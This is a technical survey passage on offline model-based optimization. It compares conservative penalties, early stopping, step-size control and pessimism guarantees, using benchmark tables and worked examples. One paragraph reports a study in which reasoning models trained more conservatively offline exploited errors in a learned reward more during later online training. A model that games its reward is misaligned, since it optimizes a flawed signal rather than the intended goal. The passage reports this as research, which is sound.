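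Yao and colleagues combined the penalty with Bayesian optimization, which uses a Gaussian process to choose which designs to try next. The search queried the surrogate in 32 rounds of 64 designs, and the method recomputed the penalty's weight in every round. They also ran the search with constant weights. The table shows the oracle's score for a single proposed design, averaged over ten runs, on four of their eight tasks. GFP is the fluorescent protein task. The average rank covers all eight tasks, and lower is better.

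| Weight w | TF Bind 8 | GFP | UTR | Molecules | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 0.586 | 1.43 | 5.65 | −52.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.535 | 1.43 | 4.69 | −4.39 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.601 | 1.43 | 5.69 | −83.9 | 3.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.654 | 1.66 | 6.49 | −43.3 | 2.4 |
| 1 (penalty only) | 0.454 | 3.74 | 5.26 | −46.8 | 4.8 |
| Recomputed in each round | 0.570 | 3.60 | 7.51 | 21.3 | 1.9 |
| Best record | 0.439 | 3.53 | 7.12 | 11.3 | |

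Yao and colleagues conclude that no constant weight was consistently best. The penalty alone did best on the fluorescent protein and worst on TF Bind 8. But a weight of 0.8 was the best constant, or tied for best, on six of the eight tasks, and its average rank was not far behind the recomputed weight's. The scores also varied widely between runs. On the molecule task, the recomputed weight averaged 21.3 with a standard deviation of 33.2. The stronger argument for recomputing is that it needs no oracle, while nobody could have known in advance that 0.8 would work well.

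When each search on the molecule task proposed 128 designs instead of one, the search without a penalty did better. Its best design averaged 135.3, compared with 122.1 for the search with the recomputed weight. Scoring only the best design in a batch favors riskier proposals, so the right penalty strength depends on how many designs the engineer can test.

The method still involves choosing how far the search can go. A threshold of zero requires designs to look at least as typical as the average record, and a looser threshold would let the search go farther. Yao and colleagues also give as a limitation that the method needs a known distribution of designs to draw random ones from. For molecules and sequences, they meet this requirement by searching in the coordinates of a network that compresses designs into numbers with a known distribution.

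### Signs of too much restraint

Some of the evidence for excessive conservatism comes from problems where part of the design is fixed. *ROMO* gives the example of a boiler whose operators can't change the temperature of the incoming air. Few records both match the fixed values and score well, so the search has to start from mediocre designs. It also started from mediocre designs on the three-variable test function, where COMs still beat plain ascent.

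The paper's other experiments are less favorable to COMs. One task is to balance the load among mobile phone base stations by changing 36 settings while 102 other features stay fixed. The starting points averaged a normalized score of 82.0. Plain gradient ascent raised the average to 93.2, COMs to 92.2 and ROMO's method to 94.4. On a version of TF Bind 8 with some design variables fixed, plain ascent averaged 0.647, COMs 0.607 and ROMO's method 0.691. On a similar version of Hopper, COMs were slightly behind plain ascent, by much less than the variation between runs.

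Only the TF Bind 8 difference between plain ascent and COMs is clearly larger than the variation between runs, so these experiments are modest evidence that COMs were too cautious, but they do not show that conservatism is a mistake. ROMO is also conservative. It trains one network that looks up similar records and another that does not, and its threshold τ limits how far the second network's average prediction may exceed the first's. This pulls the predictions toward an estimate based on similar records, while COMs lower the predictions for whatever designs the search finds.

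Yao and colleagues also ran COMs, and on TF Bind 8 its single proposed design scored 0.439 in all ten runs, the same as the best record. The design with the highest surrogate score was probably the starting point or one no better, in which case the penalty prevented any improvement. Simulated annealing, an older random search method with no penalty, reached 0.807 on the same test.

*Conservative quantum offline model-based optimization* (2025) adds the COMs penalty to surrogates built from quantum circuits. It reports a consistently better trade-off between design quality and novelty with the penalty than without it.

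Similar evidence comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns how to act from a fixed record of past behavior. In *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the program also practices on situations generated by a learned model, and a penalty lowers the estimated value of those that the data support poorly. On two tasks with a simulated running robot, a penalty weight of 5 gave noticeably worse results than a weight of 0.5 or 1. On a third task, the weight made little difference. The paper attributes the worse results to the strong penalty also ruling out useful situations that the model generated correctly.

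Too much caution may also do harm later, if training continues with new feedback. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models offline with different amounts of conservatism, then let them adapt online to a learned reward. Models trained more conservatively offline exploited errors in the reward more, with a perfect ordering across the three conditions. If these were three levels of conservatism, the evidence is weak, because three values fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues recommend calibrated conservatism over the maximum amount, and fit a curve to estimate the best level.

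### Varying the strength from place to place

A single α, τ or κ applies the same rule everywhere, although the surrogate may be reliable in one region and not in another. *UNIQ* (2026), a method for offline reinforcement learning, varies the restraint with the uncertainty at each state, meaning each situation that the program can be in. It computes a normalized uncertainty u(s) for the state s and sets

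τ(s) = τ_min + (τ_max − τ_min) · σ(−β(u(s) − 1)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. This τ is not the COMs threshold. It is an expectile, a kind of adjustable average that leans toward the better outcomes when τ is high and toward the worse ones when τ is low. Where the data cover a state well, u(s) is small and the estimate is more optimistic. Where they do not, τ(s) falls toward its minimum. At u(s) = 1, it is halfway between the two limits, and β determines how sharply it changes.

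UNIQ subtracts κ times an ensemble's disagreement from the values it trains on. Although this penalty varies from state to state, the method still chooses κ separately for each task, using statistics from records held out of training.

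## How the number of optimization steps limits the distance

A penalty changes what the search maximizes, while early stopping leaves the surrogate unchanged and ends the search after T steps. In the simplest case, both methods produce exactly the same design.

### Early stopping as a penalty

In the one-dimensional example, the surrogate is f̂(x) = x and the search starts at 0. The slope is 1 everywhere, so T steps of size η take the search to x = ηT. Maximizing x − λx²/2 takes it to 1/λ. The two designs coincide when

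λ = 1/(ηT).

With η = 0.1, ten steps therefore have the same effect as the ideal penalty strength, λ = 1, and reach a true value of 0.5. Twenty steps have the same effect as λ = 1/2, which loses the whole gain. The result depends only on the product ηT here, so ten steps of 0.1 and a hundred steps of 0.01 end in the same place.

Most surrogates are curved. Suppose the surrogate is gx − hx²/2, where g is its slope at the start and h is its curvature. If the steps are very small, the search behaves like a smooth movement that lasts for a time t = ηT, and it ends at

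x = (g/h)(1 − e^{−ht}).

With a penalty, the search ends at g/(h + λ). Setting the two equal gives

λ = h/(e^{ht} − 1).

When ht is small, the equivalent penalty is close to 1/t, as before. As ht grows, it shrinks quickly. With h = 1, it is 0.58 at t = 1, 0.05 at t = 3 and 0.007 at t = 5. By then the search has nearly reached the surrogate's peak at g/h, and further steps hardly change the design. So if the surrogate has a peak near the data, the number of steps matters little.

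The number of steps matters most where the surrogate is straight or curves upward. With h = −1, the search speeds up, moving 1.7g by t = 1, 6.4g by t = 2 and 19g by t = 3. A few extra steps can therefore do far more damage than all the earlier ones combined.

### Where the two controls differ

With several variables, the surrogate usually curves differently in each direction, so one stopping time corresponds to a different penalty strength in each. For example, the surrogate f̂(x, z) = x + 2z − z² is linear in x and peaks at z = 1. A search that starts from (0, 0) and stops at t = 1 reaches (1, 0.86), which is equivalent to a penalty strength of 1 in x and 0.31 in z. Using the same strength in both directions doesn't reach that point, since a strength of 1 gives (1, 0.67) and a strength of 0.31 gives (3.2, 0.86).

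Neither control is better in general. The table compares them for two possible true objectives.

| Surrogate's overestimate | True objective | Stopped at t = 1 | Penalty λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x²/2 | x + 2z − z² − x²/2 | 1.48 | 1.39 |
| (x² + z²)/2 | x + 2z − z² − (x² + z²)/2 | 1.11 | 1.17 |

In the first row, the surrogate is accurate in z, perhaps because z varied enough in the records to reveal the peak. Early stopping does better because the search gets most of the way to that peak while its movement in x stays limited. No single penalty strength reaches more than about 1.40. In the second row, the error grows equally in every direction, which is exactly the assumption behind the penalty. The stopped search goes too far toward the predicted peak in z.

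### When another step still helps

A search ought to stop when the next step would lower the true value. Let ĝ be the surrogate's gradient at the current design, and suppose that the true gradient differs from it by at most ε. After a small step of size η along ĝ, the true value changes by at least about

η‖ĝ‖(‖ĝ‖ − ε),

where ‖ĝ‖ is the length of the gradient. The worst case is an error that points directly along the search and so accounts for ε of the apparent slope. As long as the surrogate's gradient is longer than ε, even that error leaves some real slope to climb.

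Steps of ordinary size need a correction, because the true gradient can change during the step. If it changes by at most M per unit of distance, the step is certain to help when

η < (2/M)(1 − ε/‖ĝ‖).

With M = 1, the largest safe step size is 1 when the gradient error is half the length of the surrogate's gradient, and 0.2 when the error is nine tenths of that length. The safe step size shrinks to zero as the error approaches the length of the gradient, which is a reason to take smaller steps before stopping the search.

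In the one-dimensional example, the surrogate's slope is 1 and the true slope is 1 − x, so the error is x. The condition holds until x = 1, where the true value peaks. With more variables, the condition can stop the search too early. In the earlier example with a false slope in z, where f̂(x, z) = x + z, the error reaches the length of the surrogate's gradient at a distance of 0.52, but the true value keeps rising until 0.71. The condition stops the search early because it uses the full length of the error, including the part perpendicular to the search direction. The loss is small here, with a true value of 0.23 instead of 0.25.

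In practice, ε is unknown because the dataset contains scores, not gradients. An engineer can estimate slopes from pairs of nearby records, but measurement noise makes the estimates unreliable. If two records lie 0.1 apart and each score has an error with standard deviation 0.1, the estimated slope has an error with standard deviation 1.4, which is larger than the slope in the example. Records farther apart give steadier estimates, but only of an average slope, which is less informative about any one point.

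These estimates also apply only among the records. To extend them outward, the engineer needs to know how fast the true gradient can change. If the gradient error at the starting design is ε_0, and the surrogate's own gradient changes by at most M̂ per unit of distance, then at a distance d the error is at most

ε_0 + (M + M̂)d.

In the example, ε_0 = 0, M = 1 and M̂ = 0, so the bound equals d and gives the right stopping point. The engineer can compute M̂ from the surrogate, but M depends on the true objective. If the true objective drops sharply just beyond the data, M is very large, and the engineer can't tell this from the records.

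Searches that can measure the true objective avoid the problem by testing each step. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) studies surrogates inside a conventional optimizer of this kind. The method monitors how far the surrogate can be trusted and checks each step of its inner search on the true objective. In one version, the surrogate also influenced the optimizer's main step, and about two thirds of those attempts failed the check. An offline search has no such check and would accept every step that raises the prediction.

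### How gradient errors add up

The condition for a single step does not limit how far the search can drift over many steps. *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching* (Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues, 2024) addresses this and introduces a method called MATCH-OPT. It compares a search that follows the surrogate's gradient with a hypothetical one that follows the true gradient from the same start for the same number of steps. Its bound on the gap between the two is proportional to the largest gradient error and grows with the number of steps.

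A short calculation shows where the growth comes from. Let δ_t be the distance between the two searches after t steps. The next step can widen it in two ways. The gradient error adds at most ηε. The searches are also at different designs, where the true gradients can differ by up to Mδ_t, and this adds at most ηMδ_t. So

δ_{t+1} ≤ (1 + ηM)δ_t + ηε,

and after T steps

δ_T ≤ ε((1 + ηM)^T − 1)/M.

If the true objective changes by at most L per unit of distance, the true values of the two final designs differ by at most Lδ_T.

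When M is very small, the distance grows in proportion to T and is at most about ηTε. Otherwise it can grow exponentially with T. With η = 0.08 and M = 1, the factor multiplying ε is 46 after 50 steps and about 4.8 million after 200, by which point the bound allows almost any distance.

The bound is a worst case, and the actual drift is often much smaller. In the one-dimensional example, 50 steps of 0.08 take the surrogate search to x = 4, while the search on the true objective settles near its peak at 0.98. The largest gradient error along the way is 3.92, so the bound allows the two searches to end 180 apart. They end about 3 apart because the true objective curves downward, so the search on it keeps moving back toward the peak.

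The bound also does not identify the best T. It compares the surrogate search with a search on the true objective, which finds better designs with more steps, so a larger gap can still come with a better design, and it contains ε and M, which the engineer does not know. The bound is mainly useful for identifying what to improve in the surrogate. MATCH-OPT trains the surrogate so that its gradients account for the differences in score between pairs of records. This should reduce the gradient error between the records, but beyond them the error still depends on how well the network extrapolates.

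### Fixed step counts in practice

Most methods fix the number of steps. For COMs, Trabucco and colleagues use 50 steps on every task. They acknowledge that this choice should in principle affect the result, and mention that offline reinforcement learning has methods for making such choices from data.

They could choose the step size η using the surrogate alone. If η is too large, the search jumps about and fails to raise the prediction, so they took the largest η at which successive designs still followed the surrogate's gradient. There is no similar check for the number of steps T, because the prediction keeps rising after the true value has started to fall.

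Their step size also depends on the number of design variables, d, and is 0.05√d for continuous designs and 2√d for discrete ones. If the surrogate's gradient has length g and is spread evenly over the variables, each variable's share is g/√d, so a continuous search moves each variable by 0.05g per step regardless of d. Over 50 steps with a constant gradient, each variable moves by 2.5g. Training standardizes the variables, so with g = 1 each moves 2.5 standard deviations of the recorded values, which puts most of them well outside the data at once.

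In Design-Bench, Trabucco and colleagues run the plain gradient ascent baseline for 200 steps. With the same step size and gradient, that search can travel four times as far as a 50-step search. The COMs paper took its baseline results from Design-Bench, so the COMs and plain ascent searches it compares differ in length as well as in surrogate. On the Ant robot task, the best of 128 designs from plain ascent scored 0.293, while the best visible record scores 0.565. This is consistent with a search that ran far past its peak, and a shorter run on the same surrogate might have done better.

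When Trabucco and colleagues scored the designs after every step, COMs reached good designs and then stayed at that level, unlike plain ascent. They concluded that COMs are much less sensitive to the number of steps. But each score is only for the best of 128 designs, and many of the others may have gotten worse while the best one held steady.

There is also reason to expect the stability to end if the search runs much longer, because training lowers the predictions only at designs that about 50 steps can reach. In the one-dimensional example, COMs with α = 0.0075 moved the search by about the right distance in 50 steps. In 200 steps, the same search would go four times as far and end exactly where plain ascent ended after 50, at a true value of −4.305. The example's straight-line model is an extreme case, since a neural network can bend downward where the penalty acts. But the penalty never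 acted on designs beyond the reach of training, so there is no particular reason to expect the network's predictions to stay low there.

*Degradation-Resistant Offline Optimization via Accumulative Risk Control* (Lu, Qian and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that fits this account. Lu and colleagues ran COMs and NEMO, another method that makes its surrogate conservative, on the Hopper robot controller for 200 steps. The designs from both methods improved at first and then got worse. Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to a constant step size, which keeps moving the design farther from the data after the surrogate has become unreliable.

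### Adapting the size of the steps

One response is to learn the step size. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Policy-Guided Gradient Search*, treat the search as an offline reinforcement learning problem. A policy trained on the recorded designs and scores decides how far to move along the surrogate's gradient at each step. They report that adding such a policy to existing surrogates improved the final designs on several benchmarks. The advantage is that the policy learns from real scores how far a move can go. But those scores exist only for recorded designs, so once the search leaves them, the policy must extrapolate, like the surrogate. Offline reinforcement learning also needs its own safeguard against overestimates.

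Lu and colleagues propose accumulative risk controlled offline optimization (ARCOO), which takes smaller steps as the design becomes less like the data. It trains one network to output both the usual predicted score and a measure of risk called the energy. The energy should be low near the data and high at designs where the surrogate is likely to be wrong.

To find risky designs, the method starts from records and climbs the surrogate for K = 64 steps, adding random noise at each step. Training then lowers the energy of the records and raises the energy of the designs at the end of the climb. COMs find their end points in a similar way, but this method represents risk separately, in the energy, and leaves the predicted scores unchanged.

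The final search starts from the 128 best records. At each design x, the gradient is multiplied by

R(x) = m(E_high − E(x))/(E_high − E_low),

where E(x) is the energy of the design, E_low is the average energy of the best records, and E_high is the average energy of designs found by a noisy climb from those records. At a typical good record, R(x) equals m, the initial step size. It falls to zero as the energy approaches E_high, and the search slows to a halt.

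Suppose the surrogate is f̂(x) = x in one dimension and the energy rises linearly with distance. The noisy climb takes 64 steps of average size m, so it ends on average at x = 64m, and R(x) falls from m at the start to zero at that point. After 200 steps, ARCOO has moved about 61m, and more steps would never take it past 64m. ARCOO therefore in effect replaces the choice of T with the choice of K.

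That is still an improvement if the result is less sensitive to K than to T. On Hopper, Lu and colleagues found that raising K from 2 to 32 made the search more stable, and that values from 32 to 128 gave nearly the same results. In the straight-line case, going from 32 to 128 would have quadrupled the distance, so the real network was much less sensitive to K than that case suggests. They also varied m and K together. Halving both made the search too cautious, and it ended on a mediocre controller. Doubling both let the search reach designs that the model overestimated, and its score fell. Three settings between these extremes ended at similar scores.

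The choice of K = 64 for every task was based on those comparisons, which used Hopper's true scores. An engineer without an oracle could not have made them, although the flat region between K = 32 and K = 128 suggests that the exact value may not matter.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on six tasks with T = 200. The table shows the best score among 128 designs divided by the score of the best record, so 1 means no improvement.

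| Task | Plain ascent | COMs | ARCOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | 2.20 | 2.11 | 2.20 |
| ChEMBL | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| UTR | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.33 |
| Superconductor | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.29 |
| D'Kitty | 0.93 | 1.34 | 1.39 |
| Hopper | 1.08 | 1.89 | 1.83 |
| Average | 1.28 | 1.44 | 1.52 |

ARCOO has the highest average of the methods compared, but most of its lead over COMs comes from UTR and Superconductor, two tasks where the oracle is a learned model. On the other four, the averages are 1.62 for ARCOO and 1.60 for COMs. On Hopper, where the plots show ARCOO's stability most clearly, COMs scored slightly higher, by much less than the variation between runs. This evidence supports using ARCOO because it matches a good fixed stopping point without needing to know it, not because it finds better designs.

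In an ablation on Hopper, plain ascent used the surrogate trained together with the energy. The score still fell late in the search, but less than with a surrogate trained alone. The surrogate and the energy share a layer of the network, so learning about risk seems to have improved the predictions a little, though most of the protection came from shrinking the steps.

ARCOO's theory limits the "accumulative risk", the sum of the factors R(x) over the search, only if the energy keeps rising as the search moves. Lu and colleagues replace this sum with an integral of R as the energy rises from E_low to E_high, which equals the area of a triangle, m(E_high − E_low)/2. This integral is limited, but if the search finds a direction in which the energy stays flat, R stays the same and the search can go on indefinitely. Lu and colleagues also note that, without feedback from the objective, it is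 difficult to bound how far the final design falls short of the best one. *Diversity-Driven Offline Multi-Objective Optimization via Nested Pareto Set Learning* (2026) applies the energy model and the factor R(x) to problems with several objectives.

### Stepping backward

A search that has slowed to a halt in a risky region still returns a risky design. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Offline Black-Box Optimization via Risk Evaluation and Management*, propose a successor, COOREM, that can move back down the surrogate's gradient. It handles problems where a design must also satisfy constraints, such as a limit on the stress in a beam. One energy measures the risk of leaving the data and another the risk of breaking a constraint. These give two factors, R_O and R_C, each of which is high when the risk is low. The search multiplies the gradient by

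(R_O − σR_O^max)(τR_C^max − R_C),

with suggested values of σ = 0.1 and τ = 1.1. If both factors run from 0 to 1, the four extreme cases are as follows.

| Design | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Near the data, constraints satisfied | 0.09 |
| Near the data, constraints broken | 0.99 |
| Far from the data, constraints satisfied | −0.01 |
| Far from the data, constraints broken | −0.11 |

The search moves quickly through regions where designs break a constraint but the surrogate is reliable. Far from the data, it moves slowly against the surrogate's gradient, even if the constraints seem satisfied, because the estimate of the constraint risk may be wrong there too. Moving this way leads back toward the data only if the gradient still points away from it.

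Zhu and colleagues tested COOREM on five design problems, each with an objective to minimize. On four, its best design had a lower value than the best record that satisfied the constraints, for example 2.93 against 7.08 for a welded beam. On the fifth, a spacecraft trajectory, its best design was worse than that record, at 12.92 against 11.92. The problems have between two and ten variables, far fewer than the robot tasks, so the results don't show whether the energies would remain reliable in larger spaces.

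### Measuring stability over the whole search

If nobody knows when to stop, it makes sense to judge a method by the designs it holds at every step, instead of only the last. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SOO-Bench*, built a benchmark around this idea. For a search with true scores f(x_1), …, f(x_T), they define two ratios. The optimality indicator (OI) is the average score over the steps divided by the score of the best record. The stability indicator (SI) is the same average divided by the highest score that the search reached. They combine the two as a harmonic mean, SO = 2 · OI · SI/(OI + SI), which simplifies to

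SO = average score over the search / midpoint between the best record and the search's own peak.

The simplified form shows a drawback of SO, which can be higher for a method that never improves on the best record than for one that usually does. Suppose the best record scores 1 and a search passes through designs scoring 1.2, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9. Its average is 1.2, so OI is 1.2, SI is 0.8, and SO is 0.96. A method that returns the best record at every step has an SO of 1, so it ranks above the search. Whether that ranking is right depends on how the engineer will choose the stopping point. Someone who stops at random would gain 0.2 on average from the search.

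The ratios also depend on where zero falls on the score scale. Adding 10 to every score in the example changes SI from 0.80 to 0.97, although the search is the same. This is a practical problem for some of the benchmark's tasks, which have negative scores. The formula would give an OI of about 0.5 to a search that improved the score from −200 to −100.

The main tests use spacecraft trajectories, where the score is the negative of the total change in velocity the mission needs. For each task, Qian and colleagues sampled 1,000 designs per variable and removed the best and worst quarters. They ran each method for 150 steps, with 128 designs at a time, and averaged the results over eight runs. The table shows SO's figures for the first 50 steps on the four tasks without constraints, which have 18 to 26 variables.

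| Method | Cassini 2 | Messenger (reduced) | Messenger (full) | Rosetta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| ARCOO | 1.21 | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| Tri-mentoring | 1.26 | 1.15 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| Bayesian optimization | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.11 |
| CbAS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary method, samples designs from a distribution and shifts it toward those with high predictions, with no penalty for leaving the data. It had the highest SO on three of the four tasks, and on the other its gap to ARCOO was smaller than the variation between runs. But in Lu and colleagues' tests, it scored 5 on D'Kitty, where the best record scores 199. CbAS, which samples designs from a generative model of the data, got a perfect SI of 1.00 on all four trajectory tasks by ending with the same score as the best record. A method can therefore have high stability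 without improving on the best record, so SI needs to be read together with OI.

Qian and colleagues observed that some algorithms that had been stable got worse between steps 100 and 150. ARCOO was often the best after 150 steps, but it had also declined somewhat, which weakens the claim that its users can set T to any large number. Lu and Qian worked on both ARCOO and SOO-Bench, so this finding goes against their own interest.

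Constraints made stability much harder to achieve. On three trajectory tasks with constraints, a version of ARCOO that counts broken constraints as risk had SO values of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.69, so by this measure returning the best record would have been at least as good on all three. On the third task, this version of ARCOO scored −650 at step 50, while the best record scored −347. The other methods that Qian and colleagues adapted to constraints mostly did worse, and several often ended on designs that broke the constraints.

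## What pessimism guarantees and what it costs

If the lower confidence bound (LCB) subtracts a margin at least as large as the surrogate's error for every design, a short proof gives a bound on how far the chosen design can fall short of the best one.

### The guarantee

Suppose that |f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ b(x) for every design x. Let x* be the best design and x̂ the design with the highest LCB, f̂(x) − b(x). Then

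- f(x̂) ≥ f̂(x̂) − b(x̂), because the surrogate overestimates x̂ by at most b(x̂);
- f̂(x̂) − b(x̂) ≥ f̂(x*) − b(x*), because x̂ has the highest LCB;
- f̂(x*) − b(x*) ≥ f(x*) − 2b(x*), because the surrogate underestimates x* by at most b(x*).

Together these give f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ 2b(x*), so the suboptimality is at most twice the margin of the best design, however badly the data cover the others. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) give this proof in a footnote to *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They believe it was already folklore, and note that it holds for any problem of optimizing from data, whatever its structure.

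Plain maximization has a weaker guarantee. If x_m is the design with the highest prediction, the same steps without the subtraction bound the loss by b(x*) + b(x_m). Nothing limits b(x_m), so in the worst case the loss depends on the worst-covered design in the space.

Three designs show the difference.

| Design | Prediction | Margin | LCB | Possible true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
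| B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 1.30 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.58 to 0.62 |

Plain maximization selects B, and the LCB selects A. With a multiplier κ on the margin, B's lead over A is 0.20 − 0.35κ, so the choice switches from B to A at κ ≈ 0.57. At κ ≈ 3.3 it switches again, to C, which is certainly worse than A. Too much pessimism leads to choosing the design with the smallest margin, even if that design is mediocre.

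The LCB rule guarantees a true value of at least 0.65, and no other choice guarantees as much. But it does not guarantee a small loss. If B's true value is 1.30, choosing A gives up as much as 0.65, and the theorem's bound on the loss is 0.80 because B's margin is wide.

### When the best design is poorly covered

The proof never uses the fact that x* is the best design, so any other design x can take its place:

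f(x̂) ≥ f(x) − 2b(x).

The chosen design is therefore guaranteed to do nearly as well as any well-covered design. This guarantee requires enough data only about the design it is compared with, a requirement that Jiang and Xie (2025) call single-policy coverage in their survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a design is the simplest kind, a single choice. The guarantee for plain maximization requires all-policy coverage, which means enough data about every candidate.

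If the starting design x_0 has a margin of 0.03, the chosen design is at most 0.06 worse than x_0, provided the search ends with an LCB at least as high as the one it started with. This holds even if gradient ascent misses the highest LCB in the whole space, as it often will on a neural surrogate. The guarantee relative to x* does depend on how close the search gets to that maximum. If the search stops at a design whose LCB is ε below it, the possible loss grows by ε.

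### Why overestimates do more harm

The proof also shows which errors matter. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a bound for maximizing any surrogate at all, with or without a margin:

f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ min_x [f(x*) − f̂(x)] + max_x [f̂(x) − f(x)].

Here x̂ is the design that maximizes f̂. The minimum is small if there is at least one good design that the surrogate does not underestimate by much, whereas the maximum is small only if the surrogate overestimates no design by much. Subtracting a margin reduces the overestimates everywhere but increases the underestimates, which is worthwhile as long as at least one good design has a small margin.

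This is a worst-case bound, but Buckman and colleagues argue that a plain search usually won't do better in real problems. Good policies are rare, as working designs are, so an overestimated policy that ranks first is probably bad.

### Setting the multiplier wrong

Designers rarely know how large the margin should be. Suppose the true error is at most κ*b(x) and the designer maximizes f̂(x) − κb(x). Repeating the proof gives

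f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ (κ + κ*)b(x*) + (κ* − κ)b(x̂).

If κ is at least κ*, the last term is zero or negative, and the loss is at most (κ + κ*)b(x*). If κ is smaller, the last term is positive and depends on the uncontrolled margin of whichever design the search chose.

This explains why too little pessimism is more dangerous than too much. Raising κ above κ* increases the bound only in proportion to b(x*), which is small when the data cover the best design well. Lowering κ below κ* reduces the bound by the same small amount but adds a multiple of b(x̂), and the search can also select designs with larger margins when κ is low.

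In the one-dimensional example, the surrogate's error, x²/2, can serve as the margin b(x). Then κ* = 1, and κ equals the penalty strength λ. The table gives the loss that the theorem allows when x* is replaced by the comparison design that makes the bound tightest.

| Multiplier κ | Chosen design | Margin of chosen design | Loss the theorem allows | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
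| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 1.30 | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 8 | 6.28 | 4.5 |

The allowed loss has the same asymmetry as the actual loss. It grows without limit as κ falls toward zero, but for large κ it is at most 0.5, because the starting design has no margin and is 0.5 worse than the best.

Buckman and colleagues published a bound of the same form for reinforcement learning. Their pessimism level α runs from 0 to 1. The bound multiplies the uncertainty of a good policy by 1 + α and the largest uncertainty of any policy by 1 − α. Setting α = 1 always minimizes the bound, because the largest uncertainty is at least as large as the good policy's. Buckman and colleagues say the best α generally lies between the extremes, but the argument for that has to come from outside the theorem. Margins that hold with high probability are usually larger than the actual errors, so a designer who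 subtracts them in full may give up real improvements.

### Where valid margins come from

The theorem is only as useful as the margin. The simplest source is repeated measurement. Suppose that a laboratory has tested each of 100 designs at least once, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. The average of n measurements has a standard deviation of σ/√n, and with 95% probability

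b = σ√(2 ln(100/0.05)/n)

covers the error of all 100 averages at once. With σ = 0.1, a design tested once has a margin of 0.39 and a design tested 100 times has a margin of 0.039. If the best design is one of those tested 100 times, the LCB rule loses at most 0.08, even if everyone ignored the other 99. Plain maximization could lose up to 0.43.

The margin has to hold for every design the search could choose, so it widens as the number of designs grows. The formula gives 2.4 standard deviations for a single design, 5.3 for all 65,536 sequences in TF Bind 8, and about 18 for all 20^56 variants of the GB1 protein fragment. The growth is slow, but this calculation assumes someone has measured every design, which nobody can do for GB1.

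For designs without measurements, the margin has to come from the structure of the objective. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, derive one for objectives that are linear in known features. If φ(x) is the list of features, the margin is

b(x) = β √(φ(x)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(x)),

where Λ adds up the products φφᵀ over the records, plus a small constant that makes it invertible. The margin is small when the records contain plenty of evidence about the features of x, even if x itself is not among them.

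Suppose a design has two parts, each with an old and a new setting. The records contain 100 measurements each of old–old, new–old and old–new designs, but none of new–new. An additive model estimates new–new as the sum of the two mixed designs minus old–old. This combines the errors of three averages, so the estimate's standard deviation is √3, or about 1.7, times that of a recorded design. The LCB therefore barely penalizes new–new, although nobody has built it. But the margin accounts only for noise and assumes additivity, so it is wrong if the two new settings interfere with each other.

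A penalty on distance from the data is a cruder margin. If the surrogate fits the records exactly, and the surrogate and the objective change by at most L̂ and L per unit of distance, the error at x is at most L + L̂ times the distance to the nearest record. With this bound as the penalty, the theorem limits the loss to 2(L + L̂) times the best design's distance from the data. Buckman and colleagues analyze a related penalty on policies that depart from the behavior that produced the data. They describe it as an uncertainty penalty with a trivial measure of uncertainty. It does not shrink as data accumulates, so the method is not guaranteed to find the best policy even with unlimited data.

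Margins built on the same linear model can also differ in shape. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) compares a family of methods indexed by p. Each method keeps a set of plausible values for the model's d coefficients and scores a policy by the worst of them. The set is an ellipsoid when p = 2 and closer to a box when p = ∞. Let v be the best design's features, rescaled by how much the records vary in each direction. Up to a shared factor, the loss is at most √d times the length of v for the ellipsoid and at most the sum of the absolute values of v's entries for the box.

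If there are 100 features and the best design is unusual in only one of them, the bound is ten times smaller with the box. If the design is equally unusual in all 100, the two bounds are the same. The box is never worse, up to logarithmic factors, and Li and colleagues prove that it is the only member of the family near-optimal for every kind of problem in their comparison. The amount a designer loses to pessimism therefore depends on the shape of the margin as well as on the data.

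Jiang and Xie describe a more general approach, version-space pessimism, for objectives that aren't linear. The method takes every function in a chosen family that fits the records almost as well as the best one, and scores each candidate by the lowest value any of these functions gives it. If the family contains the true objective, this score is a lower bound on the candidate's true value.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the family is f(x) = x − cx²/2 with c between 0 and 2. All these curves nearly agree on records close to 0. The lowest is x − x², which peaks at x = 0.5, so the search chooses that design, whose true value is 0.375. If the designer knew that c was at most 1, the search would find the optimum. If the family contained only straight lines, the records would narrow it to slopes near 1, and the minimum of the remaining lines would rise forever. The guarantee comes from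 the assumption about the family, which the records cannot confirm.

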